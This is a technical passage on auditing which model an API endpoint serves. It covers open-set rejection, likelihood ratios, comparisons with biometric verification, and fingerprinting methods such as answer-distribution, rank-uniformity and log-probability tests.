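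Extreme-value methods try to avoid the need for example strangers. They model how far genuine samples stray from their own class and reject anything that strays further. The best-known is OpenMax, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) introduced. As *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) explains, OpenMax first averages the network's activations over each class's training samples. It then takes the samples furthest from this average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to their distances. For a new sample at distance *d* beyond a starting point *t*, the fitted curve gives

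$$w(d)=1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-t}{\lambda}\right)^{k}\right],$$

where λ sets the scale and *k* the shape. A value near 1 means that hardly any genuine sample was so far out. OpenMax reduces the class's score accordingly and moves what it removes to an extra class called "unknown". With *t* = 0.2, λ = 0.3 and *k* = 2, a sample at distance 0.3 has a *w* of about 0.1, so a class score of 10 falls only to about 9. At distance 0.8, *w* is 0.98 and the score falls to about 0.2. OpenMax rejects the sample if "unknown" ends up with the highest score.

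*Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021) applies OpenMax to radio transmitters, in preference to a cut-off set by hand. OpenMax still has settings to choose. In the original experiments, fitting the curve to more of the distant samples made the network better at rejecting inputs from unknown classes, but above 20 samples per class its performance on known classes fell. This is awkward for a verifier of AI systems, who may have fewer than 20 enrolment samples per model in total.

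*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) compared OpenMax with EVM, another extreme-value method, which models distances between classes. OpenMax worked well on images from unknown classes that were far from every known class. EVM did much worse than a plain softmax cut-off when the unknown classes differed from the negative examples used to tune it. For a verifier with few samples, a cut-off set using held-out relatives of the known classes seems a better starting point.

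All these rules answer "unknown" when a sample matches nothing enrolled, but evidence that is too weak to decide calls for a different answer. A verifier can handle this case with two thresholds, accepting claims below the first, rejecting those above the second, and collecting more samples or asking a person about those in between. Erlygin and Zaytsev argue that distance from the threshold is a poor guide to which cases need a second look, because it ignores how close together the enrolled identities are and how ambiguous the text is. Their measure accounts for both. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 at picking out errors in authorship attribution, against 0.15 for a measure based on the text's ambiguity alone. Both scores come from a setting that wrongly accepted half of all unknown authors.

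### What an alarm is worth

The chance that a particular accusation is true depends on both the test's error rates and the base rate, the share of endpoints that really are substituted. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 (5%) serve a substitute, and that the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 7.3%, the equal error rate Bruckner measured.

| | Claim rejected | Claim accepted | Total |
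|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Honest | 69 | 881 | 950 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The test catches 46 of the 50 substitutions, but it also flags 69 honest endpoints, so only 40% of its alarms are right. Its acceptances are much more reliable, since just 4 of the 885 accepted endpoints (about 0.45%) serve a substitute.

The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate. It is the probability of the result if the endpoint is substituted, divided by its probability if the endpoint is honest. For an alarm this is 0.927/0.073, or about 12.7. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior odds:

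$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{50}{950}\times 12.7\approx 0.67.$$

Odds of 0.67 to 1 equal a probability of 40%, as in the table. If only 1% of endpoints were substituted, the same alarm would be right about 11% of the time. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier study of shadow APIs, in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. At that base rate, an alarm would be right about 91% of the time. The 45.8% figure came from imperfect tests, so it is only a rough prior, but an alarm about an undocumented reseller deserves more weight than one about a provider with a good record.

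The auditor also has to weigh the harm from each type of error. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed substitution, the auditor should accuse only when the posterior odds exceed 10 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 19, this requires a likelihood ratio of 190, which is 15 times the ratio from one alarm.

A second test can help. If two tests with these error rates make errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 161. About 43 of the substituted endpoints and 5 honest ones would then fail both tests, so about 89% of the endpoints that fail both would be substituted.

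However, two tests often make the same errors because the same harmless change triggers both. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran five models with three different system prompts each and used two published text-comparison tests to compare them with the same models without a prompt. Each test was meant to reject an unchanged model 5% of the time. The weights never changed, so every rejection was an error. One test rejected 10 of the 15 runs and the other rejected 8, including 7 that the first had also rejected. If each test had rejected only 5% of runs and their errors had been independent, both would have rejected the same run about once in 400 runs.

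Even a small overlap in the two tests' false alarms makes joint alarms much less reliable. Suppose 3% of honest endpoints have a hidden prompt that always sets off both tests, and the rest of each test's 7.3% false-alarm rate is independent. Both tests then wrongly flag about 30 honest endpoints instead of 5, and the share of joint alarms that are correct falls from 89% to 59%.

It helps to choose tests that fail for different reasons. *AgentProv*'s own test is based on which of several equivalent tools a model picks, not on wording. It wrongly rejected only one of the 15 runs, though both text tests had rejected that run too. Parikh used the number of input tokens that a provider bills for. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Gemma 4, identified itself as Gemma 4, and billed for the number of tokens expected from Gemma 4. A hidden prompt might explain one of these observations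 but is unlikely to explain all three.

Parikh's audit also shows that an endpoint can differ statistically from other providers' endpoints without serving a substituted model. He compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and corrected for the number of tests, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged differences should be due to chance. The comparison flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints, but 18 still matched the claimed model better than any other. Of the remaining four, one was the Gemma 4 endpoint, another behaved like the claimed model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unresolved. Most of the 22 differences were probably real, since providers use different reasoning settings and prompts, but only one led to a well-supported finding of substitution.

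### Scores that look like probabilities

The ratio of 12.7 is the same for every alarm, although a distance far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one just over it. A verifier can instead estimate a likelihood ratio for the measured distance by comparing how common such distances are among impostor trials and among genuine ones. The result is calibrated if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the claims rated 90% likely to be false should turn out to be false.

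Raw scores are rarely calibrated, even when they are built from probabilities. In Parikh's near miss, an endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash matched Qwen 3.8 27B better by 0.25 nats per question. A nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability, so the margin over 96 questions is 24 nats, or odds of 26 billion to one. Yet the endpoint's best match changed when Parikh repeated the test, and he does not claim that it serves Qwen. The odds would be valid only if every answer were an independent draw and nothing except perhaps the model had changed since enrolment, but a hidden prompt or a new reasoning setting can shift dozens of answers at once.

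### Searching many references

If each comparison in a one-to-many search has a 1% false match rate and the comparisons are independent, a stranger compared with 165 references has an 81% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>165</sup>) of matching at least one. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false match rate of about 0.03% per comparison. At Bruckner's equal error rate of 7.3%, a stranger would match about 12 of the 165 models on average.

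In practice the comparisons are not independent, because related models behave alike. An unenrolled model from the Qwen family may match several Qwen references, while one with no relatives in the library may match none. The overall chance of a false match is therefore lower than 81%, but the errors are concentrated on unenrolled models with relatives in the library.

Choosing only the best match avoids a long list of false matches, but the best match can still be wrong. Scagnetto's heartbeat network had an equal error rate of 2.53%, yet it ranked the right person first only 81.2% of the time in a test set of about 20,000 people. A low error rate in one-to-one trials therefore does not guarantee good identification.

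### How to judge a published error rate

A published rate is a good forecast only if the test resembles the verifier's real task. The first check is whether training, calibration and testing used different identities. Scagnetto's network was right almost 100% of the time about the people it had trained on, so an evaluation on those people would have been very misleading. Choosing the threshold on the test set is also misleading, and *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* criticises studies that do this and report only the best result. An equal error rate has a milder form of this problem, because researchers use the test trials to find the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. A verifier has to fix its threshold beforehand and will usually get two unequal rates.

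For open-set tests, researchers should also hold out whole model families. Wang, Xie and colleagues rightly kept their final unknown models out of all training and calibration. But there were only four, all from families with two enrolled members, and the detector had trained on another left-out model from each of those families. The experiment fairly tests whether the detector notices a new member of a known family, but it gives little information about a model from a new developer. The choice of unknown models can also affect the result, so *FLIPS* (2026), which fingerprints models through pseudo-random sequences, repeats its open-set test with five different draws of unseen models and configurations.

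Genuine trials should include the variation that honest systems show in use. In Bruckner's genuine trials, both halves of a model's answers came from the same mix of providers. When he compared the same model at different providers, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the distance would have led to rejection at a threshold that accepts 5% of impostors. Some of the 10 may be real substitutions. If all 10 are honest and 5% of endpoints are substituted, only about one in seven rejections at that threshold would be a real substitution.

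The number of trials can make a result look more precise than it is. Bruckner's 27,060 impostor trials all come from pairing 165 models with each other, so one unusual model affects hundreds of them. His false reject rate of 7.3% comes from only 165 genuine trials, of which about 12 failed. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 12%. In the example of 1,000 endpoints, that range alone would put the share of correct alarms between about 29% and 55%.

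Confidence intervals should therefore treat the identity, not the query, as the unit. One way is to resample models at random, keeping all of each model's queries together, and measure how much the result varies. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this for their closed-set test in one harness. They identified the correct model for 91.4% of 360 samples from 24 models, with a 95% interval of 85.5% to 96.4%. Treating the samples as independent would have given an interval about half as wide.

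A result with no errors needs the same care. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), so sixty clean trials are still consistent with an error rate of about 5%. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared each of 36 models with itself, the *AgentProv* test accepted all 36, which is consistent with a false reject rate of up to about 8%. The test also rejected all 630 pairs of different models. If those were independent trials, the upper limit on the false accept rate would be about 0.5%, but that is too optimistic because the pairs all come from the same 36 models in 13 families.

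The rule also shows when an experiment is too small for the rate it reports. Scagnetto gives results for a false accept rate of 0.01% in an open-set test with 6,000 impostor recordings, which amounts to an expected 0.6 false accepts. Even if the system had accepted none of the recordings, the true rate could be as high as 0.05%.

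## How verifying software differs from verifying people

Enrolment, equal error rates and impostor trials all come from biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour. Biometrics relies on each person having one body that changes slowly, and on anyone the system might confuse with them being a different person with a separate body. The verifier also usually controls the camera or scanner. None of this holds for software, but software allows tests that nobody could run on a person.

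### What biometrics relies on

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set rules for checking who is logging in to a service. A biometric system may falsely match no more than 1 in 10,000 impostors in any demographic group, using one fixed threshold for everybody. It should also fail to match fewer than 5% of genuine users. Testers must follow ISO/IEC 19795-1, an international standard for measuring biometric performance. This limit on false matches covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger under somebody else's name. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107, covers presentation attacks, which are attempts to fool the sensor with something like a mask or photograph.

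Bodies stay recognisable for a long time. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. Current algorithms still ranked it first when he searched with a 2021 picture. Children are harder to recognise years later. One algorithm, searching for people enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier, missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Heartbeats are also stable over time, though less distinctive than faces. Scagnetto compared eight measurements from recordings made 6 to 18 months apart, and their average rank correlation was 0.955 for the same patient and 0.895 for different patients.

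These results also depend on controlled recording. Scagnetto used only one model of heart monitor and removed outliers. Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of poses, lighting, sharpness and other conditions. As a head turns away from the camera, both false matches and false non-matches increase, and a picture of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly when compared with a picture of a stranger. At a passport gate, the operator can avoid most of these problems by choosing the camera and telling travellers where to stand.

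### Copies and relatives

Assuming that people are separate individuals already causes problems with twins. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, tested face-recognition algorithms on photographs of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 10,000 comparisons between strangers gave a false match. Five of the best algorithms then wrongly matched identical twins in at least 99.5% of comparisons, and fraternal twins of the same sex in 78 to 85%. Algorithms that were more accurate on the general population were no better at telling twins apart. A threshold strict enough to separate twins would have rejected too many genuine users to be practical.

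About 3% of babies born in the United States are twins or other multiples, so the designer of a system that verifies people can treat twins as an exception. In software, close relatives of the target model are likely to be the usual impostors, because customers are less likely to notice a quantised copy or a smaller model from the same family than an unrelated model. A student model, which a developer trains on the target's outputs to answer as the target does, is also a relative, even though it may share no weights with the target.

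Suppose a test falsely accepts 1 in 10,000 unrelated models but 99.5% of close relatives, as the face algorithms did with identical twins. If one substitute in twenty is a close relative, the test will accept about 5% of all substitutes, roughly 500 times the rate a researcher would find by testing only unrelated models.

Even unrelated people resemble each other more in some groups than in others. Grother reports one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold intended to give 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. The algorithm wrongly matched pairs from one Eastern European country about once in 24,000 comparisons, but pairs from one West African country about once in 1,550. An average over everybody would hide this difference, which is a good reason for NIST to apply its limit to every group. A verifier of models should similarly report error rates for each model family,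 since some families may be much more alike than others.

Exact copies of a model are even harder to tell apart. Anyone with the weights can run them in thousands of places. A fingerprint of the model can't show which copy produced an answer, whereas a face match is supposed to identify one person.

One set of weights can also have many names. Bruckner worked from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The catalogue often listed the same weights separately as a dated snapshot, an alias for the latest version, a free tier, or a variant with different reasoning settings. He removed the duplicates because some impostor trials would otherwise have compared a model with itself.

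Developers can also merge two models by combining their weights, which gives the result two parents. The closest biometric equivalent is a face morph, one picture blended from two people's faces. Grother explains how an accomplice can apply for a passport with a morph so that an attacker can travel on it too. The morph is fraudulent because a passport should belong to one person, but a merged model may be legitimate, and the owners of both parents may be right to say that it descends from theirs.

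### Sudden changes

People cannot change their vein patterns at will, but a provider can replace a model overnight and keep its name. An alias for the latest version exists to allow this. Bruckner warns that verifiers have to refresh their references after updates, and he measured stability only over a short period.

NIST allows a biometric system to update a stored template with new samples as the user changes. This is fairly safe for faces, because a new picture that closely matches the template is very probably of the same person. It is riskier for a model endpoint, because a provider could move towards a cheaper model in steps small enough that the verifier accepts each one and updates the template to match. The verifier should therefore update a template only with samples from a trusted source.

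Parts of an agent can change separately. Suppose a company keeps its coding agent's name, tools and instructions but replaces the model, while a rival puts the old model into a different harness. Either company could claim to have the original agent. Before testing that claim, the verifier has to decide whether "the original agent" means the model, the harness or the exact combination.

Instructions can also change a model's behaviour. In most of the *AgentProv* runs, a system prompt alone made the text tests give wrong results, whereas a person needs some effort to disguise their voice or walk. A provider could use prompts to make one model resemble another or harder to recognise.

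### No sensor to trust

When a customer tests an endpoint, the provider controls everything between the question and the answer, so the customer has no equivalent of the camera at a passport gate. In biometrics, an injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data directly into the system. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* lists injection attack detection among the new requirements in NIST's current guidelines. NIST's accepted methods for checking the capture device include authenticating the sensor and examining signed information about it. Without an attestation from the provider, an API customer can do neither, so every answer is as hard to trust as data that might have bypassed the camera.

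The provider may also ignore settings the verifier thinks it controls. Bruckner asked providers to switch off reasoning, but 14 combinations of model and provider sometimes returned it anyway, in 2,486 of about 326,000 responses. He could exclude these because the reasoning was visible. Some well-known chat models used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer but showed no reasoning. He couldn't tell what the extra tokens were for, so he left those models out.

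Presentation-attack tests often check for liveness, meaning that the face or finger belongs to a living person who is present. Liveness doesn't apply to a model, but a verifier can look for freshness, or evidence that the system computed its answer just now. NIST describes protocols that include a nonce, a value used only once, so that a recording of an earlier exchange won't match the new one. A verifier of models can get a similar effect by randomly rewording its probes.

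A verifier can also look for signs that answers were stored. Bruckner searched for cases where a model always gave the same answer despite random sampling and also replied unusually fast. Of 2,040 question-language combinations with only one answer, 14 had a typical response time below half the model's norm, but none was fast enough to suggest a stored reply. A fresh answer is only limited evidence of identity, because a provider can forward a new question to the genuine model and return its answer.

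### Deciding what counts as the same model

Biometric researchers also have to choose what counts as an identity, though their choice is easier. Pilarek and colleagues treated every finger as a separate identity, so one dataset of 100 people contained 600 identities. A model's identity has at least three reasonable definitions, which can conflict.

Two models are the same under the strictest definition only if their weights are identical. This is easy to check if you have both files, but a 4-bit copy counts as a different model even if no customer would notice the difference.

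A looser definition requires only that behaviour match within some tolerance, which can lead to contradictions. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, and model B is 0.1 from both model A and model C. B then counts as the same as A and the same as C, but A and C may be 0.2 apart and so count as different. A long series of small fine-tunes can therefore move a model's behaviour far from the original even though each step passes the test.

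The third definition is descent from the same weights. Descent runs in one direction, for example from a base model to its fine-tune.

The right choice depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a developer publishes a model, M, under a licence that covers anything derived from its weights. One provider serves M unchanged. Another serves a copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. A third has lightly fine-tuned M on customer-service conversations. The developer has since released a successor, trained from scratch under a separate licence. A verifier measures how far each is from M's reference fingerprint, with these invented results:

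| System | Distance from M | Customer checking quality | Owner checking M's licence | Investigator seeking the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, unchanged | 0.10 | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| 4-bit copy | 0.15 | Impostor | Genuine | Genuine |
| Light fine-tune | 0.20 | Impostor | Genuine | Genuine |
| Successor | 0.35 | Impostor | Impostor | Genuine |

The customer paid for M at full precision, so only the first system counts as genuine for them. The owner wants to find everything M's licence covers, which includes the copy and the fine-tune but not the successor. The investigator tracing an attack first wants to know whose models to ask about, so all four systems count.

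At a threshold of 0.25, the test makes no errors for the owner, but it accepts two of the three impostors for the customer and rejects one of the four genuine systems for the investigator. At a threshold of 0.12, it makes no errors for the customer but rejects two of the three genuine systems for the owner. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher explains which related systems counted as genuine.

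The labels can also change with the details. If the provider openly sold a 4-bit version, that copy is genuine for the customer. If the customer ordered "the latest version", the successor is genuine and M is the impostor. Once the investigator knows the developer, they may next ask whether the same group carried out two attacks. Thousands of people may have M, so finding it in both attacks is weak evidence that one group carried out both. Finding a private fine-tune that only one group has would be much stronger evidence, and for this question M should count as an impostor of the fine-tune.

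Real distances may not fall in that order. In Bruckner's data, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.227 between the same model's answers at different providers. If 4-bit storage changes a fingerprint less than a change of provider does, no threshold on this distance will work for the customer. Bruckner also found that one of Nvidia's models, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, behaved more like Qwen models than like any Llama model he tested, so an owner who relied on this distance would not have recognised it as a derivative.

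The three verifiers may therefore need to measure different things. The customer needs features that quantisation changes but a new server doesn't. The owner needs features that survive fine-tuning, which may mean looking at the weights. Hanaoka and colleagues similarly propose distinguishing twins by the pores and skin patterns in high-resolution photographs, because these may differ even when genes have made the faces nearly identical.

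### What is easier with software

A verifier can question a model far more often than it can scan a person. Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34.44, about 21 cents per model. The equal error rate was 23.3% with one combination of task and language, 10.6% with eight, and 7.3% with all forty. The gains shrink because more questions reduce random noise but can't separate two models that behave alike.

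Repeated attempts help an impostor in a login system, because each one is another chance to match. NIST therefore requires a delay after five failed biometric attempts in a row, or ten if the system detects presentation attacks. When verifying an endpoint, the verifier decides how many answers to collect and judges them together, so one lucky answer is not enough for an impostor to pass.

The verifier can also control test conditions more tightly with software than with people. It can keep the prompt and temperature fixed while changing one other setting. It can start each trial with an empty context, so the model has no record of earlier questions, whereas a person gets tired and may learn how the test works. This advantage is weaker when a service stores memories between conversations.

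Software also makes it easier to obtain difficult impostors. Hanaoka and colleagues depended on photographs taken at twins festivals and by immigration officials. They discarded many of the festival pictures because the records were missing or contradictory, with person A listed as B's twin and B as C's. A verifier with open weights can make relatives of a model by quantising, fine-tuning or merging it, and will know exactly how each one was made. For a closed model, only the developer or somebody it trusts can do this.

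A verifier that holds the weights may also be able to determine whether one model descends from another by looking inside both models, even when their answers no longer look alike.

### What to borrow from biometrics

Some practices for verifying people apply directly to software, including enrolling identities from a trusted source, fixing the threshold before the test, and measuring errors on identities not used in training. Grother describes the threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets, and this is just as true for models.

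The capture envelope is also useful for verifying software. A reference fingerprint could list the prompts, temperatures and reasoning settings for which it is valid, and the verifier could decline to judge samples outside them. An endpoint that refuses nearly every probe may resemble another only because both provide so little information, as with two 32-by-24-pixel images of faces.

NIST's caution about biometrics also applies to model fingerprints. NIST allows biometric login only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a device that holds a secret key. One reason is that a false match rate measured with people who aren't trying to imitate the user does not account for deliberate impersonation. NIST treats the accept rate for presentation attacks, such as fake fingerprints, as a separate measurement, which should be below 7%. A single error rate for model fingerprints would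 mix careless substitution with deliberate deception.

The 1 in 10,000 standard will be hard to apply to models. By the rule of three, showing a false match rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent impostor trials with no errors. Face-recognition researchers can draw on millions of people, but Bruckner had only 165 models, many of them related. There are probably too few independently trained language models for anyone to run that many independent trials.

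## Checking which model a service is running

Anyone with an account and a little money for queries can audit an endpoint. The audit tests one claim, that the endpoint serves model X, in five steps.

### The steps of an audit

The verifier first needs a trusted reference. For a closed model, this is usually the developer's own API. For an open-weight model, the verifier can download the weights and run them, which also reveals the model's token probabilities. The verifier also has to decide which deployments to accept as genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, accepted versions of each Llama model at 32 and 16 bits per weight, and counted an endpoint as deviating only if its answers differed from both. Earlier samples from the same endpoint can also serve as a reference, but they only let the verifier detect changes, so an endpoint that has served a substitute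 since its first day would pass.

The second step is to choose the queries. They should look like ordinary traffic, in case the provider treats audits differently, and resemble the customer's intended work. In Gao and colleagues' audit, programming problems and general instructions exposed more deviating endpoints than requests to continue a Wikipedia paragraph. The service and the reference model should get the same prompts, temperature and length limit.

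Third, the verifier fixes the number of queries before seeing any results, since anyone who keeps sampling until something looks odd will eventually find something. The number depends mostly on how much traffic the provider might divert. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which deals with gateways that mix models, gives the budget as

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q},$$

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one of the substitute's answers gives it away, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. If a provider diverts 10% of requests, half of the substitute's answers are recognisable and the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a miss, the budget is 3.0/(0.1 × 0.5), or 60 queries. At 1% diverted it is 600.

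These are minimum figures because the formula assumes that one suspicious answer is enough to detect diversion. If 5% of honest answers also look suspicious, an honest endpoint will produce about three suspicious answers in 60, and the endpoint that diverts a tenth of its requests will produce about six. A verifier would need many more than 60 queries to tell them apart reliably.

Fourth, the verifier compares the two sets of answers. Most of the methods below give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. The verifier should set the cut-off from tests on honest deployments, for the reasons given earlier.

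The last step is to report the deviation without calling it fraud. The report can state how much the endpoint's answers differed from the reference, on which dates and with which settings. Bruckner released every raw response with its time and provider so that the companies he names can check or dispute the measurement.

### One-word answers

Bruckner's July 2026 study shows how little an audit can cost. He started with the 342 models in OpenRouter's catalogue and excluded, among others, duplicates, specialised models and models that always reason before answering. This left 165 models from 53 providers. He asked each model for random or favourite numbers and colours, and for random letters, words, animals, cities and coin flips, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. He repeated each question thirty times at temperature 1, or fifteen times for the most expensive models. The 326,047 responses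 cost $34.44 in total.

The method works because models are bad at being random. In the median combination of task and language, a model gave its favourite answer 71% of the time. Bruckner compared answer distributions by their Jensen-Shannon divergence and measured how the equal error rate changed with the number of combinations:

| Combinations used | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
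| Equal error rate | 23.3% | 13.2% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 7.3% |

An audit collects fifteen answers for each of sixteen combinations, so it takes 240 requests. That costs a few cents for the most expensive models and hundredths of a cent for typical ones.

However, these error rates come from comparing two halves of one collection. When the reference came from another provider, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880, meaning that an impostor looked closer to the reference than a genuine endpoint did in 12% of comparisons instead of 2.9%. The 12% is the better guide for a customer, who would compare a reseller's sample with the developer's reference.

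In the study, 10 of the 34 pairs of providers serving the same model were further apart than the impostor cut-off, which is the distance that 95% of pairs of different models exceed. The largest distance was 0.716, between Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart. That is less than the median distance between different models, 0.463, so Bruckner overstates the result in writing that such pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. Besides updates and permitted quantisation, Bruckner lists caching as an innocent cause. Microsoft and OpenAI might also have been serving different dated versions of GPT-4.

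Another anomaly was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Its distance from an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was 0.141, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers, so the two are indistinguishable on this test. The test doesn't show why they match. A company can build on open weights where their licence allows it, and light fine-tuning for business tasks might hardly change which colour a model names as its favourite. A routing error between OpenRouter and the provider would produce the same result.

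In the opposite case, the Nvidia derivative of Llama 3.3 behaved more like Qwen. Bruckner thinks heavy further training erased the habits it had inherited. Such mismatches are common. When he guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbour, he was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance, so an unexpected neighbour is weak evidence of a model's origin.

Leaving out models that always reason first is a serious limitation, because they include some of the most capable and expensive models, which a dishonest reseller would have good reason to fake. Bruckner thinks answers that follow a reasoning phase could have fingerprints too, but detecting them would need a separate method.

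### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compared longer answers, which contain more information than one word, using maximum mean discrepancy with a kernel based on Hamming distance. The kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same token. For example, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" match in two of three positions.

The researchers tried the test on models they had altered, using 25 prompts, with ten answers to each prompt and 50 tokens per answer. In the median case, the test detected the alteration 77.4% of the time. It could also detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When one model was swapped for another, the test was right every time except within the Llama family, where it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of runs.

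"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had published. The most expensive single test cost $0.93. This is still the best-known result of its kind, but it is more than two years old and is weak evidence of what those companies serve now.

Such results are hard to interpret. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Yet the answers looked like Llama's with less variety, which a lower temperature could produce without any change of model. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.) A deviation also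 doesn't have to mean worse answers. On programming problems, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

A verifier that has the weights can use a test that needs fewer queries to the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint once and to their own copy of the model 100 times, then use their copy to score all 101 answers. At each position, the copy ranks every possible token by probability, and the score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer whose three tokens ranked first, first and tenth scores (0 + 0 + 2.30)/3, or 0.77.

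If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 70 of the 100 local answers, its percentile is 0.70. One percentile proves nothing, but over many prompts the percentiles of an honest endpoint should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. To measure how far they depart from this, Zhu and colleagues sort the *n* percentiles from the lowest, *p*<sub>1</sub>, to the highest, *p<sub>n</sub>*, and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic *W*:

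$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(p_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

For four evenly spaced percentiles (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875), the sum is zero and the statistic is 0.02. For 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the statistic is 0.61 because the endpoint keeps returning tokens that the reference model ranks low. The endpoint does not have to return probabilities, and the prompts can be ordinary user questions.

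Zhu and colleagues also tested live endpoints. Llama 3.2 3B failed in 96% of repeated trials at one provider, Nebius, and 99% at another, Novita. The same model failed in 9% of trials on a different graphics processor in their own laboratory. A Mistral model at Hugging Face failed the Hamming test every time but failed the rank test 19% of the time. Hugging Face's service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place, so hardly any positions matched. When the researchers put the space back, the Hamming test's failure rate dropped to 21%.

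A more recent method, *KBF* (2026), uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and rejected none of the 16 controls. With so few controls, that result is still consistent with a false rejection rate of up to about 17%.

### Token probabilities

A much cheaper test is possible when a service returns token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They repeat this several times, average each token's log probability, and compare the averages from two periods. If two tokens averaged −0.10 and −2.40 last week and −0.16 and −2.10 today, the absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.30,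 and the test statistic is their mean, 0.18.

Rounding makes the values fluctuate even if nothing has changed, so a difference of 0.18 could come from rounding alone. A permutation test checks this by repeatedly shuffling all the measurements into two random groups and counting how often the groups differ by at least 0.18.

The method was tested on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, made by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on exam questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the method's clearer advantage over the exam questions is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with this method, $332 with the exam questions and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test. The method could detect a single step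 of ordinary fine-tuning, but it had much more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the weights far less.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged a change only if the log probabilities had moved by more than 1.0 on average (a factor of about 2.7 in probability). Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

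The test cannot identify what changed, because new weights, a new system prompt and a new processor can all alter the probabilities. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means somebody had altered the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The test also works only on endpoints that return token probabilities, and only 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded did so. Chauvin and colleagues therefore see the method as a cheap alarm that a verifier can use to decide when to run a fuller audit.

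### Quantised copies and mixed traffic

Secretly serving a quantised copy of a model is tempting because its answers are so similar to the original's. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Cai and colleagues, which found that a classifier trained to recognise models by their writing could not detect quantised copies. Asking a model for its name also did not reveal its size, version or quantisation. Cai and colleagues also showed that providers can hide a substitution by making it only on randomly chosen requests or by serving the real model for benchmark questions.

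Zhu and colleagues measured the first two problems together. They replaced a growing share of an endpoint's answers, from none to all, with answers from a quantised copy of the model, and recorded how often each test detected the substitution. Each score below is the detection rate averaged over all these shares. A test that raised alarms only at its permitted 5% false alarm rate would score 0.05.

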